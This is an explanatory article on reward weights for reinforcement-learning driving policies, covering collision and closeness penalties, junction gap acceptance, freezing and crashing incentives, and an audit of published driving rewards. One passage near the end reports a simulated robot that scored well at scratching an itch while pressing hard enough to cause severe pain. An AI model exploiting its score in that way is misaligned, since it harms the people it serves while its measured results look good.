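Abouelazm and colleagues chose a weight of 50 by trial for events that end the drive. The car loses 50 points for leaving the road. For a collision, it loses 25 points plus up to 25 more in proportion to speed, which gives it a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid contact. It earns 50 points for arriving, or 25 if it is too far to one side. There is no penalty for running out of time, so that the reward does not discourage a long wait for other vehicles to pass.

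### What the risk term changed at simulated junctions

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward in CARLA, at junctions without traffic lights. The policy used camera images and laser scans to choose a target speed and a sideways position, from which a planner worked out the path. They trained it on seven junctions and tested it on three new ones. They compared a version trained with the full reward to one trained without the risk term, keeping the other reward terms, network, training length and settings the same.

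| Traffic density | Risk term | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
| 0.5 | yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | no | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
| 0.75 | yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | no | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| 1.0 | yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

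Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum. The paper reports that the risk term cut collisions by 21 percent on average, but this figure is the average of three drops of 15.9, 23.4 and 23.9 percentage points. In relative terms, the collision rate fell by about two-fifths, which is a better result than "21 percent" suggests.

More frequent road exits offset much of that gain. The car almost never left the road without the risk term, but did so in up to one drive in eight with it. When collisions and road exits are counted together, the improvement shrinks from 21 points to between 11 and 12. The penalties don't explain the exits, since the reward never penalises a collision more than leaving the road. A likelier cause is that the risk field pushes the car away from other vehicles in every direction, including towards the kerb. Abouelazm and colleagues describe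 the exits as a necessary trade-off between keeping a distance and completing the task, but their experiment cannot show that it was necessary because they tried only one weight for the risk term.

The car became safer with little loss of progress. Average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell slightly in heavy traffic. The share of the route covered rose at every traffic density, and at the lowest density it went from 72 to 79 percent. At these crash rates, collisions are the most common reason the car stops making progress, so safety and progress barely conflict. They might conflict more for a policy that crashes once in ten thousand drives.

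The comparison also leaves open how much the RSS radius and the elliptical shape contributed. The alternative in the test was no closeness cost at all, and a plain headway penalty might have done as well. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) argues for a risk field on the more general ground that it guides the policy before any collision happens, which would apply to simpler graded penalties too. (Whether such a cost is a real part of the goal or only helps with training is a separate matter.)

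### Can a safe gap emerge from crashes alone?

The designers of the Farama Foundation's highway simulator want the simplest reward from which adequate behaviour can emerge. They expect a car to keep its distance simply because the car ahead might brake. They say that finding a reward that produces realistic driving is a hard problem that their project does not try to solve.

The gap that the policy learns to keep depends on the relative sizes of the time cost and the collision penalty. In the running example, suppose that the car drives its kilometre at 10 m/s behind another vehicle and closes the gap from two seconds to one. It arrives a second earlier and saves 0.1 point of time cost. With a collision penalty of 100 points, the shorter gap scores higher unless it causes at least one extra crash in every thousand drives. A closeness cost of slightly more than 0.001 point per second at the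 shorter gap would outweigh the time saving over the 100-second drive. Without a closeness cost, the policy has to learn the value of the longer gap from collisions that it may hardly ever see.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy on a reward with terms only for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. They then tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. The policy kept a safe gap less consistently than a rule-based planner that made about the same progress, scoring 62.5 out of 100 on the benchmark's time-to-collision measure compared with the planner's 93.8.

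The policy had trained in self-play, in which copies of itself drove all the other vehicles, and this probably explains part of the result. In a set of difficult traffic scenes, it caused a collision in 0.5 percent of runs among its own copies and in 4 percent among vehicles that followed a standard car-following model. It had learned to keep a margin that suited traffic made up of its own copies. The difference between the two collision rates was even larger with a more elaborate reward that included terms for comfort and lane position.

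In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) tested more directly whether a heavier collision penalty can replace a closeness cost by training a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars. The pillars stayed in the same places apart from a random drift of up to 15 millimetres, and the policy could not observe their size or exact position. Each step carried a small penalty, so detours reduced the total reward. Hao reasoned that a collision penalty is the same everywhere outside a pillar, so the best path skims the pillar's surface.

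The alternative was a potential, a charge that grows as the arm comes closer. For each pillar it is

closeness = ((80 − d) / 80)² if d is below 80 millimetres, otherwise 0

where d is the distance to the surface, or zero inside the pillar. Hao trained with pillars of 30 millimetres radius and tested with radii up to 55 millimetres:

| Collision penalty per step | Potential | Average clearance, training size | Reached the goal without contact, largest pillars |
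|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 9.6 mm | 9.5% |
| 5 | no | 9.9 mm | 8.8% |
| 10 | no | 17.3 mm | 18.0% |
| 0.2 | yes | 47.9 mm | 89.4% |

Making the collision penalty 25 times larger had almost no effect. Making it 50 times larger helped in some training runs, but only two in ten still succeeded more than half the time with the largest pillars. All thirty runs that used the potential did. The wider clearance made the path about 19 percent longer. Hao does not rule out that an even larger penalty would work, though it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

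With pillars of the size used in training, the 50-fold penalty cut the collision rate from 6.5 to 1 percent. The policy kept about as much clearance as the training conditions required, and problems arose when the pillars were larger. This fits the self-play result and suggests a limit to the highway designers' argument: crashes in training can teach a policy to keep a margin against the hazards that occur there, while a distance-based penalty can also leave room for worse hazards.

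Hao's arm task is very different from driving. Apart from the drift, the pillars stay still, and they never brake, speed up or give way as other vehicles do. Contact did not end the run, so the arm could pass through a pillar and still collect its reward for arriving. The buffer was also a fixed number of millimetres and, like any fixed distance, did not account for speed.

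## How the weights decide between going, waiting and crashing

The car at the junction has a gap of about five seconds in front of it and must turn now or wait. Under the running example's reward, the choice depends on which option has the higher total of points.

### The decision at the junction

If the car goes now, it risks a collision and spends some time close to another vehicle. If it waits for a clear gap, it pays the time cost for longer. It earns the same 10 points of progress either way, so progress drops out of the comparison. On average, going scores higher when

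p × K + λ × D < c × W

where p is the chance of a collision if the car goes now, D is the number of seconds it would spend inside the two-second margin, and W is the number of seconds of waiting it would save. Suppose that one such turn in a thousand ends in a collision, that the car spends two seconds inside the margin, and that a clear gap will come in ten seconds:

- The collision risk costs 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 point.
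- The closeness costs 2 × λ points.
- The wait costs 0.1 × 10 = 1 point.

Going and waiting score the same when λ is 0.45. The car goes below that value and waits above it. If the next clear gap is half a minute away, the car loses 3 points by waiting, and the threshold rises to λ = 1.45.

The inequality leaves out the reward for the rest of the route, which a collision also forfeits. At these odds, that loses at most another 0.01 point. If the later gap is also risky, p and D stand for the extra risk and closeness of going now.

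Traffic engineers describe the same decision with one number, the critical gap. In the classical models that *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes, 2018) builds on, a driver on the minor road accepts every gap longer than this and rejects every shorter one. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) puts the critical gap at stop-controlled junctions at about 6 seconds for crossing and 4 seconds for merging. Reward weights also give a self-driving car a critical gap. Both p and D shrink as the gap gets longer, so a higher λ makes the car wait for a longer gap.

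Human drivers also get impatient, and both Abhishek and colleagues and *Congestion analysis of unsignalized intersections* (2018) include impatience in their models. The inequality leaves it out, because W counts only the waiting still to come. A car that has waited five minutes treats the next gap the same as the first, unless it has learned from the long wait that traffic is heavier than it expected.

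### When the car never goes

Suppose no clear gap ever comes and waiting carries no penalty. Staying put scores zero. Going scores 10 points for the route, minus 0.1 for the collision risk and minus 2 × λ for the closeness. If λ exceeds 4.95, the car never enters the main road.

The cautious vehicles that Distelzweig and colleagues simulated seem to have been in this position. One stood at a junction for the whole simulation, and another reversed to make room for an aggressive vehicle turning across its path. If a crossing keeps time-to-collision under their 8-second threshold for more than a second, the penalty exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. The reward function includes a very small time penalty, but it applies only to vehicles that are moving or accelerating, so waiting is not penalized.

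A reward with no progress term gives the car no reason to move. *DriveMind* (2025) and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) both tested TIRL-SAC, a method whose only reward is a penalty for collisions. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the TIRL-SAC car covered 14 metres per drive, with a collision rate of 0.083. The fastest method it was compared with averaged 25 km/h, with a collision rate of 0.293. If these rates are per drive, the TIRL-SAC car crashed more often for the distance it covered, with about six collisions per kilometre compared with 2.7 for the faster car.

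A car can also freeze when the weights make going the better choice, because it has to learn this from experience, and an untrained policy crashes far more often than it arrives. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) explains that if penalties are much more likely than reaching the goal, the policy's estimate of its future reward becomes too low. Training then makes actions such as accelerating less likely, because they have mostly led to penalties. The paper's alternative is to drop the explicit penalty and make the goal unreachable after a collision, which prevents the estimate from becoming too low.

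Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, met the same problem when they trained a simulated car to park between two others. Their reward combines a time penalty, credit for entering the parking lane, penalties for distance and crookedness, a collision penalty and a bonus for parking well. When the collision penalty outweighed the bonus and the credit for getting closer, the car stayed idle on the open road or drifted away from the bay. They attribute this to early training, when the car learns that entering the narrow space will probably end in a large penalty.

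Each trained policy was scored from 0 to 100 over 1,000 attempts, with zero for any collision. Combinations of settings sampled from across the allowed ranges averaged 26.7, and the best combination found scored 95.6. Eleven reward settings and three learning settings were tuned together, so the gap does not measure the effect of the collision penalty alone. The paper also does not report a penalty value at which the car stops trying to move forward.

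Some cars freeze for reasons other than the weights. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested policies with every penalty at the highest value used in training, and the car became blocked in 17 percent of CARLA scenarios. In some of these, it had pulled out to pass a vehicle, met an oncoming one, and braked. The oncoming vehicle braked too, and neither moved again. In that reward function, a collision at very low speed subtracts about 1 point and each waypoint adds 0.25, so trying to get past would increase the expected reward unless the chance of a collision was at least one in five. Sisask and colleagues think their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In the other blocked cases, the car stopped in the middle of a tight turn, perhaps because it had never trained on such turns.

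### When crashing beats waiting

A time penalty gets the car moving, but it can also make crashing score higher than waiting. Suppose a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane for good. The reward function deducts c = 0.1 point for each second of waiting and K = 100 points for a collision, which ends the drive and so stops the time penalty. Crashing scores higher once the wait exceeds K / c = 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If the expected wait is longer than that, crashing immediately scores best, because waiting first only adds to the loss. With a time penalty of 1 point per second, the limit falls to 100 seconds.

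Abouelazm and colleagues use this case to motivate their risk term. They point out that a human driver would wait as long as the obstacle was there, but a trained car may drive into it. They argue that adjusting the weights may make this less likely without solving the underlying problem, which is that the reward penalises the collision but not the risky driving before it.

Their own reward does not fully remove the incentive either. Under the published weights, a stationary car loses 0.125 point per step through the desired-speed term. A car that collides at close to zero speed loses 25 points, the same as for 200 steps of standing still. A risk penalty for approaching the obstacle adds somewhat to the loss from a collision, but it applies only while the car is still driving, and the car loses points near the obstacle whether it hits it or waits beside it.

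Several choices keep a car from reaching this point. A six-minute time limit caps the penalty for waiting at 36 points in the running example, well below K. Discounting also limits the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, waiting forever adds up to a penalty of only 1 point. A designer can also give a crashed car the time penalty for the rest of the time limit, so that crashing never reduces the total time penalty. Saleem and Kim let a stuck car end the drive without hitting anything and without a further penalty, reasoning that it has already been losing points for standing still.

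### One weight in light and heavy traffic

Both W and D depend on how busy the road is. Suppose that the main road has one stream of vehicles, arriving at random at an average rate of q per second, and that the car wants a gap of T seconds. Its average wait is

(e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

which grows much faster than the traffic does. If the car turns down the five-second gap and holds out for 7.5 seconds, the Texas allowance for a left turn, it loses those five seconds and then this average wait. The table keeps p at 0.001 and D at 2 seconds:

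| Vehicles per hour | Average wait after the five-second gap | Total wait saved by going now (W) | The car goes now if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 s | 7.9 s | 0.35 |
| 900 | 14.6 s | 19.6 s | 0.93 |
| 1,800 | 75.5 s | 80.5 s | 4.0 |

With λ at 0.5, the car waits on the quiet road but forces its way into the same tight gap on the two busier ones, even though its weights are the same on all three.

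D can also have the opposite effect. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, vehicles pass two seconds apart on average, so a car that has joined the stream will often be inside the margin whichever gap it took. Suppose this adds up to 30 seconds over the drive. Waiting for a better gap doesn't reduce that time, so the penalty affects whether the car should go but not when. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 15 points, more than the 10 that the route is worth, so if there is no penalty for waiting, the car never leaves the junction. The same is true at any λ above 0.33. On the quiet road, the car would have spent two seconds inside the margin and lost only one point at λ = 0.5.

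The same λ can thus make a car drive rashly or freeze as traffic gets heavier, depending on whether the reward penalizes time taken. In the junction tests by Abouelazm and colleagues, heavier traffic brought more crashes. With the risk term, the collision rate doubled from the lightest to the heaviest traffic, while the share of drives that timed out stayed at 0.0 percent. Even without the risk term, at most 1 percent timed out. The weights may not be the whole cause, because heavy traffic is also harder to perceive and predict.

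### Step length, units and the number of vehicles

A weight's effect can change even when its value in the code doesn't. In the running example, a closeness penalty of 0.4 point per second is 0.04 point per step if steps last 0.1 seconds. If an engineer halves the step length to make the simulation more accurate but leaves the 0.04 unchanged, the penalty doubles to 0.8 point per second. That is above the 0.45 threshold, so if the progress reward and time penalty are still correct per second, the car will wait where it used to go.

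The reward that Distelzweig and colleagues use is open to this error because it mixes the two conventions. It multiplies the credit for moving along the lane by the step length, so the credit per second stays the same if the step length changes. The penalty for low time-to-collision is a flat 0.1 point per step, so halving the step length would double the penalty per second.

Dividing by the step length causes a different shift. In the reward by Abouelazm and colleagues, a step at the full 6 m/s earns 1 point however short it is, so a 100-metre route at that speed is worth about 167 points with 0.1-second steps and 333 with 0.05-second steps. The total risk penalty also doubles, so its ratio to progress stays the same. But the collision penalty stays between 25 and 50 points, so it counts for half as much relative to progress and risk.

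The planner in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates possible futures and divides the collision penalty by the number of steps until the collision, because a collision further in the future is less likely to happen in practice. Halving the length of each step therefore halves the penalty for the same collision, since it is then twice as many steps away.

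Step length can be unclear even in a published paper. Özkaya and Gauger give it as 0.1 seconds in one place and 0.016 seconds in another, so their largest time penalty, 0.1 point per step, is either 1 point per second or about 6.

Changing the units of a linear term multiplies its weight, as when progress is measured in metres instead of kilometres. In a curved term, it also changes the shape of the curve. Using feet instead of metres in the exponential penalty from Makantasis and colleagues would reduce the penalty at one metre beyond the minimum safe distance from 0.37 to 0.04, so the car could drive much closer to other vehicles with almost no penalty.

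The number of nearby vehicles matters whenever a reward adds up a separate penalty for each one, as Xie and Liu's does. If the car turns into a gap and spends the same two seconds too close to both the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind, the total penalty is 4 × λ instead of 2 × λ. The value of λ at which the car switches between going and waiting then drops from 0.45 to 0.225. Penalizing only closeness to the most dangerous vehicle, as Abouelazm and colleagues do, avoids this doubling.

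The progress reward can also grow with the number of vehicles. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* describes a system that directs all the automated vehicles at a junction. It is rewarded for the distance each one covers and receives a single bonus when they have all reached their destinations. Doubling the number of vehicles doubles the progress reward but leaves the bonus unchanged. A closeness penalty for every pair of vehicles would grow even faster, since four vehicles form six pairs and eight form 28.

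Route length has a similar effect in Saleem and Kim's reward. Above a minimum, their arrival bonus grows in proportion to route length, and it also rises with each training stage. Unless the collision penalty rises too, it becomes smaller relative to the bonus on longer routes and later in training.

### Experiments with different weights

Distelzweig and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured safety and speed in vehicle traffic. They used one policy that takes the reward weights as an input, so they could change its driving style without retraining it. They tested it on 1,000 difficult scenes based on recorded traffic, in which a standard car-following model controlled the other vehicles.

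| Change to the normal driving style | At-fault collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 8.95 m/s |
| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 m/s |
| Time-to-collision charge switched off | 4.8% | 9.69 m/s |
| Comfort penalty switched off | 3.9% | 9.79 m/s |
| Speed limit cut from 20 to 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 m/s |

Cutting the collision weight and switching off the closeness penalty had almost the same effect on crashes. The closeness penalty slowed the car by about 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for the higher collision weight. The comfort penalty slowed the car even more, with little effect on crashes. Driving much more slowly barely reduced crashes, perhaps because most of these collisions happen at junctions and in dense traffic, where the car is already slow.

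The tenfold cut in the collision weight reduced the full penalty by less than tenfold, because the penalty also includes 0.1 point for each m/s of speed. At 9 m/s, it fell from 3.9 points to 1.2. The differences in crashes are small in absolute terms. In 1,000 scenes, 3.7 and 4.9 percent are 37 and 49 collisions, and chance could account for part of that gap.

Sisask and colleagues also varied the collision weight, giving each simulated vehicle a random value between 0 and 1. Late in training, 49 percent of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1. About 19 percent of all pairs of vehicles would include such a vehicle, so these pairs were roughly four times as likely to collide as the rest. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a collision with a careless one. Raising the penalty for hitting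 the edge of the road had an effect only at low values. Vehicles with a weight above 0.25 all avoided the edge about equally well.

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, compared seven fixed weightings, but for cars turning right across the path of a pedestrian. Learned policies controlled both the car and the pedestrian, so the results describe how the two behave together. The reward has a penalty of 200 for a collision, a bonus of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty for unrealistic speeds. It has no closeness cost. The three weights always add up to 1, apart from rounding:

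| Collision weight | Goal weight | Speed weight | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 11.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 13.8% | 76.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 15.3% | 72.8% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 18.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 21.7% | 78.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 23.5% | 77.9% |

More weight on the goal generally led to more goals reached and more collisions, but the trade-off worsened further down the table. From the first row to the third, goals reached rose by 3.3 points and collisions by 2.6. From the third row to the sixth, goals reached rose by only 2.2 points, while collisions rose by 7.9.

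Equal weights led to worse safety and completion than most of the other weightings, so a designer who starts there can improve both together. The third and fifth rows have the same ratio of collision weight to goal weight and differ only in the share given to realistic speed, yet their collision rates are almost 5 points apart. Tuning the collision and goal weights against each other is therefore not enough when a third term is active. Pu and colleagues list one result per weighting with no range between training runs, so differences of a point or so are hard to interpret.

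*CorrectionPlanner* shows a similar pattern, with further reductions in collisions bringing larger losses of progress, although it varies how far ahead the planner checks for collisions rather than a reward weight. Looking seven steps ahead instead of one cut the collision rate from 2.19 to 1.63 and the progress score from 96.53 to 91.42. More than half of the lost progress came from the increase from five steps to seven, which lowered the collision rate by only 0.05.

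Weights should matter most where making progress means getting close to other vehicles, and the tests in *Driving is a Game* are consistent with this. The planner's weights mattered little on a general benchmark. Removing the collision terms hurt performance more on a second benchmark, built around lane changes among other vehicles, than on the first.

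## Testing the weights before training

Calculating the return for a few imagined drives by hand can reveal some faults in the reward weights faster than training a policy. Knox and colleagues based an audit on this idea, published as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a drive, so they wrote to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

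The audit consists of eight checks. Four look for definite faults: reward shaping that may change which policy is best, rankings of drives that contradict what people agree on, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes. The other four only give warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts the damage to the car twice. The checks on rankings and risk tolerance bear most directly on the balance between progress and safety, and both need only simple arithmetic.

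### A parked car against a crash

The ordering test takes two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way and checks whether the reward function agrees. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway along its route. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards. (In the tenth paper's task, a collision appears to be impossible.) Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score than the parked car:

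| Task and year of the paper | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junction with a blocked view, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving in CARLA, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Motorway with overtaking, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
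| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving from camera images, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The crash figure in the top row follows from the published reward. The audit gives −515.71 instead, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed, but its later calculations for this reward use the full penalty.

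Most of the seven fail by a wide margin, because progress points accumulate throughout the drive while the collision penalty applies only once. On the roundabout, the car gains 4.9 points per tenth of a second at 5 m/s and loses 10 for a collision, so about one metre of driving makes up for the penalty. In the 2017 CARLA reward, total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, the same amount the car gains by moving forward 0.02 millimetres. Knox and colleagues add that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game, but excluding it still leaves six failures out of eight.

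These returns are undiscounted, but discounting would not reverse any of the seven failures. The car collects its reward before the crash, so discounting reduces the crash penalty more than the reward.

Weights that fail the test still discourage crashes, because a completed drive scores highest in every row and a crash forfeits the points for the rest of the route. The fault matters when the car cannot drive the route safely, perhaps because of thick fog, and should stay where it is.

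In the running example, a crash halfway scores 5 − K, so any collision penalty K above 5 points passes the test. Some newer reward functions would fail it. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.5 points per unit of distance, up to half a point per step for speed and 10 points for arriving, and subtracts 5 for a collision. The paper does not state the unit of distance, but its speeds are in metres per second and its average returns lie between 338 and 415, which suggests metres. If so, a collision cancels 3.3 metres of progress. The result hardly depends on the unit, because a car that crashed halfway would keep very roughly half of a return near 400 and lose 5 points, while a parked car would score zero.

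In Yang and colleagues' tests, one system scored higher than another despite colliding more often. A policy trained by plain reinforcement learning collided in 10 percent of 30 test runs and averaged 344 points, while a system based on imitating human drivers collided in 6.6 percent and averaged 338. The difference was a single collision, so it illustrates the fault in the reward but is weak evidence about the two methods. Their own system had no collisions in its 30 runs, but it also includes an optimiser that rules out paths through obstacles, so its safety does not depend on the 5-point penalty alone.

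Li and colleagues' 2026 reward subtracts 40 points for a crash and gives 1 point per unit of distance, again probably a metre. Their trained policy reaches returns of nearly 200. If most of that comes from distance, a crash halfway scores about 100 − 40 = 60, which is again more than the parked car scores. The parked car would score higher only if the bonus for completing the route, which is missing from their list of settings, made up more than 120 of the 200 points.

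### The crash rate at which driving and parking tie

A reward can pass the ordering test and still be reckless. The test involves a certain crash, whereas on real drives a crash is only a possibility, so the designer also needs to know how large a chance of crashing the weights allow. The indifference test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. If p is the chance that a trip ends in a crash halfway, the two tie when

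return if parked = (1 − p) × return if completed + p × return if crashed

Rearranging this gives the number of completed trips per crash:

(1 − p) / p = (parked − crashed) / (completed − parked)

The crashed trip adds half a route, so

km per collision = (completed trips per crash + 0.5) × route length

In the running example, without closeness or time costs, a completed trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash halfway 5 − K. Driving and parking therefore break even at (K − 5) / 10 completed trips per crash. Since the route is 1 km long, including the half trip that ends in the crash makes this one crash every K / 10 km. With K = 100, driving scores higher on average than parking for any car that crashes less than once every 10 km.

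Such a driver would be too dangerous to license. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, counts 6,180,241 police-reported crashes in 3.294 trillion vehicle miles, or one per 858,000 km. To match that rate, K would have to be about 8.6 million.

That figure counts a crash between two cars once, although each car's reward function would apply its own penalty. The NSC, the US National Safety Council, lists 10.9 million vehicles in the same crashes, and 23.3 million when its estimate of unreported crashes is included. The last number may be the fairest comparison with a simulator that registers every contact. K still comes out in the millions whichever count the designer uses:

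| Standard | km per collision | K needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running example as first set | 10 | 100 |
| Drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 | about 2,000 | 20,000 |
| One US vehicle, unreported crashes included | 228,000 | 2.3 million |
| One US vehicle, police-reported crashes | 484,000 | 4.8 million |
| All US traffic, police-reported crashes | 858,000 | 8.6 million |

Knox and colleagues' audit used a drunk teenage driver as a rough lower limit on the safety American society accepts. They took the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds, who may legally drive, and multiplied it by 37 for a blood alcohol level at which driving is illegal for everyone. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Seven score even a drive that is certain to end in a crash above parking, so driving and parking never tie. The other two score driving and parking equally at one collision per 0.11 km and one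 per 1.02 km. Even the stricter of these favours driving for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

Counting crashes by distance makes the two rewards look somewhat worse than they are. Their routes are only about 20 and 40 metres long and consist almost entirely of junctions and bends, where crashes are most likely, while the American averages include long stretches of empty motorway. Counted by trips, the first reward ties at one crash in six and the second at one in 26, which is still far too many. Route length also affects the running example. If a completed trip earns 10 points whatever its length, K = 100 allows one crash per 10 km on 1 km routes but only one per 100 km on 10 km routes.

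The result also depends on how the parked car is scored. Both of these rewards give it a time penalty until the time limit, which makes driving look better by comparison. If the parked car scored zero instead, it would tie with the moving car at 0.26 km per collision in the blocked-view junction reward. In the crowd-driving reward, even a perfect trip scores −31, so the parked car would score higher however safely the moving car drove.

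Closeness and time penalties make the test stricter by reducing what a completed trip is worth. If these penalties build up evenly and leave a net N points for a completed 1 km trip, the car ties with the parked car at K / N km per collision. A car that spends ten seconds of its trip inside the two-second margin at λ = 0.5 nets 5 points, so with K = 100 the tie moves from 10 km to 20 km. The running example's time penalty of 0.1 point per second has a larger effect. A car averaging 10 m/s loses 10 points over the trip, which cancels its whole progress reward, so it ties with the parked car even if it never crashes.

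### Learning under a realistic penalty

One objection is that a realistic penalty would make learning impossible. A policy that still crashes often may learn not to move, like Özkaya and Gauger's parking car. With K at 8.6 million, a half-trained policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages about −860,000 points per trip, while standing still scores zero. Designers who keep the penalty low may be trying to avoid this.

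Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. The policy would have correctly learned that it does not yet drive well enough to be on the road. But they do not think the final reward function should be lenient because policies crash early in training. One remedy is to start from a policy that already drives fairly well. The other is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves.

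The K / 10 rule shows how such a schedule could work. Driving scores higher than parking as long as K is less than ten times the number of kilometres the policy drives per crash. A policy that crashes every kilometre can learn with K below 10, and one that crashes every 100 km can learn with K below 1,000. The low penalty is temporary, so once K reaches its full value, the best-scoring policies are the same as if K had been set there from the start.

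The audit proposes this schedule but leaves testing it to future work. The last stages would probably be the hardest. At 10 m/s, a car that matches the American average crash rate drives for 2.7 years between crashes. Very few training drives would contain a crash, and each crash would subtract millions of points, so the average return would vary widely for reasons mostly unrelated to how well the policy drives.

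### Weights tuned by trial and error

Eight of the ten author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had followed much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, then changed the weights or terms and repeated the process until the driving looked satisfactory.

The reward function is supposed to define the problem, but designers who tune it this way adjust it until one particular solution looks good. The weights may then suit only the algorithm and length of training used during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on the weights, which gives the final policy far more time to exploit any flaw than the policies they watched had. A later comparison of algorithms on the same reward will also tend to favour the one used to tune it.

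They do allow two kinds of tuning. Designers may adjust a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward, since shaping is part of the training method. Designers may also change the true reward if watching the car has taught them something about what they want from a drive, but not merely because the change helps the car learn.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how far rewards overfit in this way. Their simulated agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should eat as often as possible, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. They wrote 5,196 reward functions by assigning different points to the four combinations of hungry and thirsty, trained agents on each and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking,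 with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One reward function produced a total score of 232,055 over training with one common algorithm and 107 with another.

They also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for this task. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy differed from the intended behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that, with some standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. A typical mistake was to give each situation the points it seemed to deserve without considering how the points would add up over time. One participant gave a few points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent does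 best by drinking water for ever.

One of the audited driving rewards has a weakness similar to that of the grid with food and water. The 2020 reward with a motion planner gives points at every planning step for distance from other vehicles. A parked car with no other vehicle within 20 metres receives 2,700 of these points in six minutes. Its total is negative only because the penalty for not moving is larger.

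Language models can now tune reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, reads the results and revises the reward. The revisions soon bring diminishing returns, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and the models mainly adjust the coefficients. One of the systems, CARD, runs a version of the ordering test before each round of training. It keeps recorded attempts from earlier rounds and checks whether a proposed reward ranks the successful ones above the failures.

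Even with automation, people still need to watch the result. In the benchmark, which uses simulated robots instead of cars, one robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Its training score did not measure that force well enough to prevent this.

### Near misses

Both of the worked tests leave out closeness. Knox and colleagues assume that the car incurs no avoidable penalties before it crashes, so it loses no points for closeness before impact. This can hide large differences between rewards. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends an earlier reward, which subtracts 200 points for a collision, by subtracting another 200 for every step in which time-to-collision is below a threshold. Two such steps lose more points than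 a crash does under the earlier reward, but both tests would give the same results for the two rewards on the audit's imagined drives.

The running example has the same gap. With λ = 0 and K at 8.6 million, the weights match the American crash rate exactly, yet the car loses no reward for following one second behind another vehicle for the whole drive unless it crashes. With K = 100, following at one second instead of two was worthwhile unless it caused an extra crash in every thousand drives. With the higher K, one extra crash in 86 million drives would be enough to outweigh the benefit, but no training run is likely to measure a risk that small.

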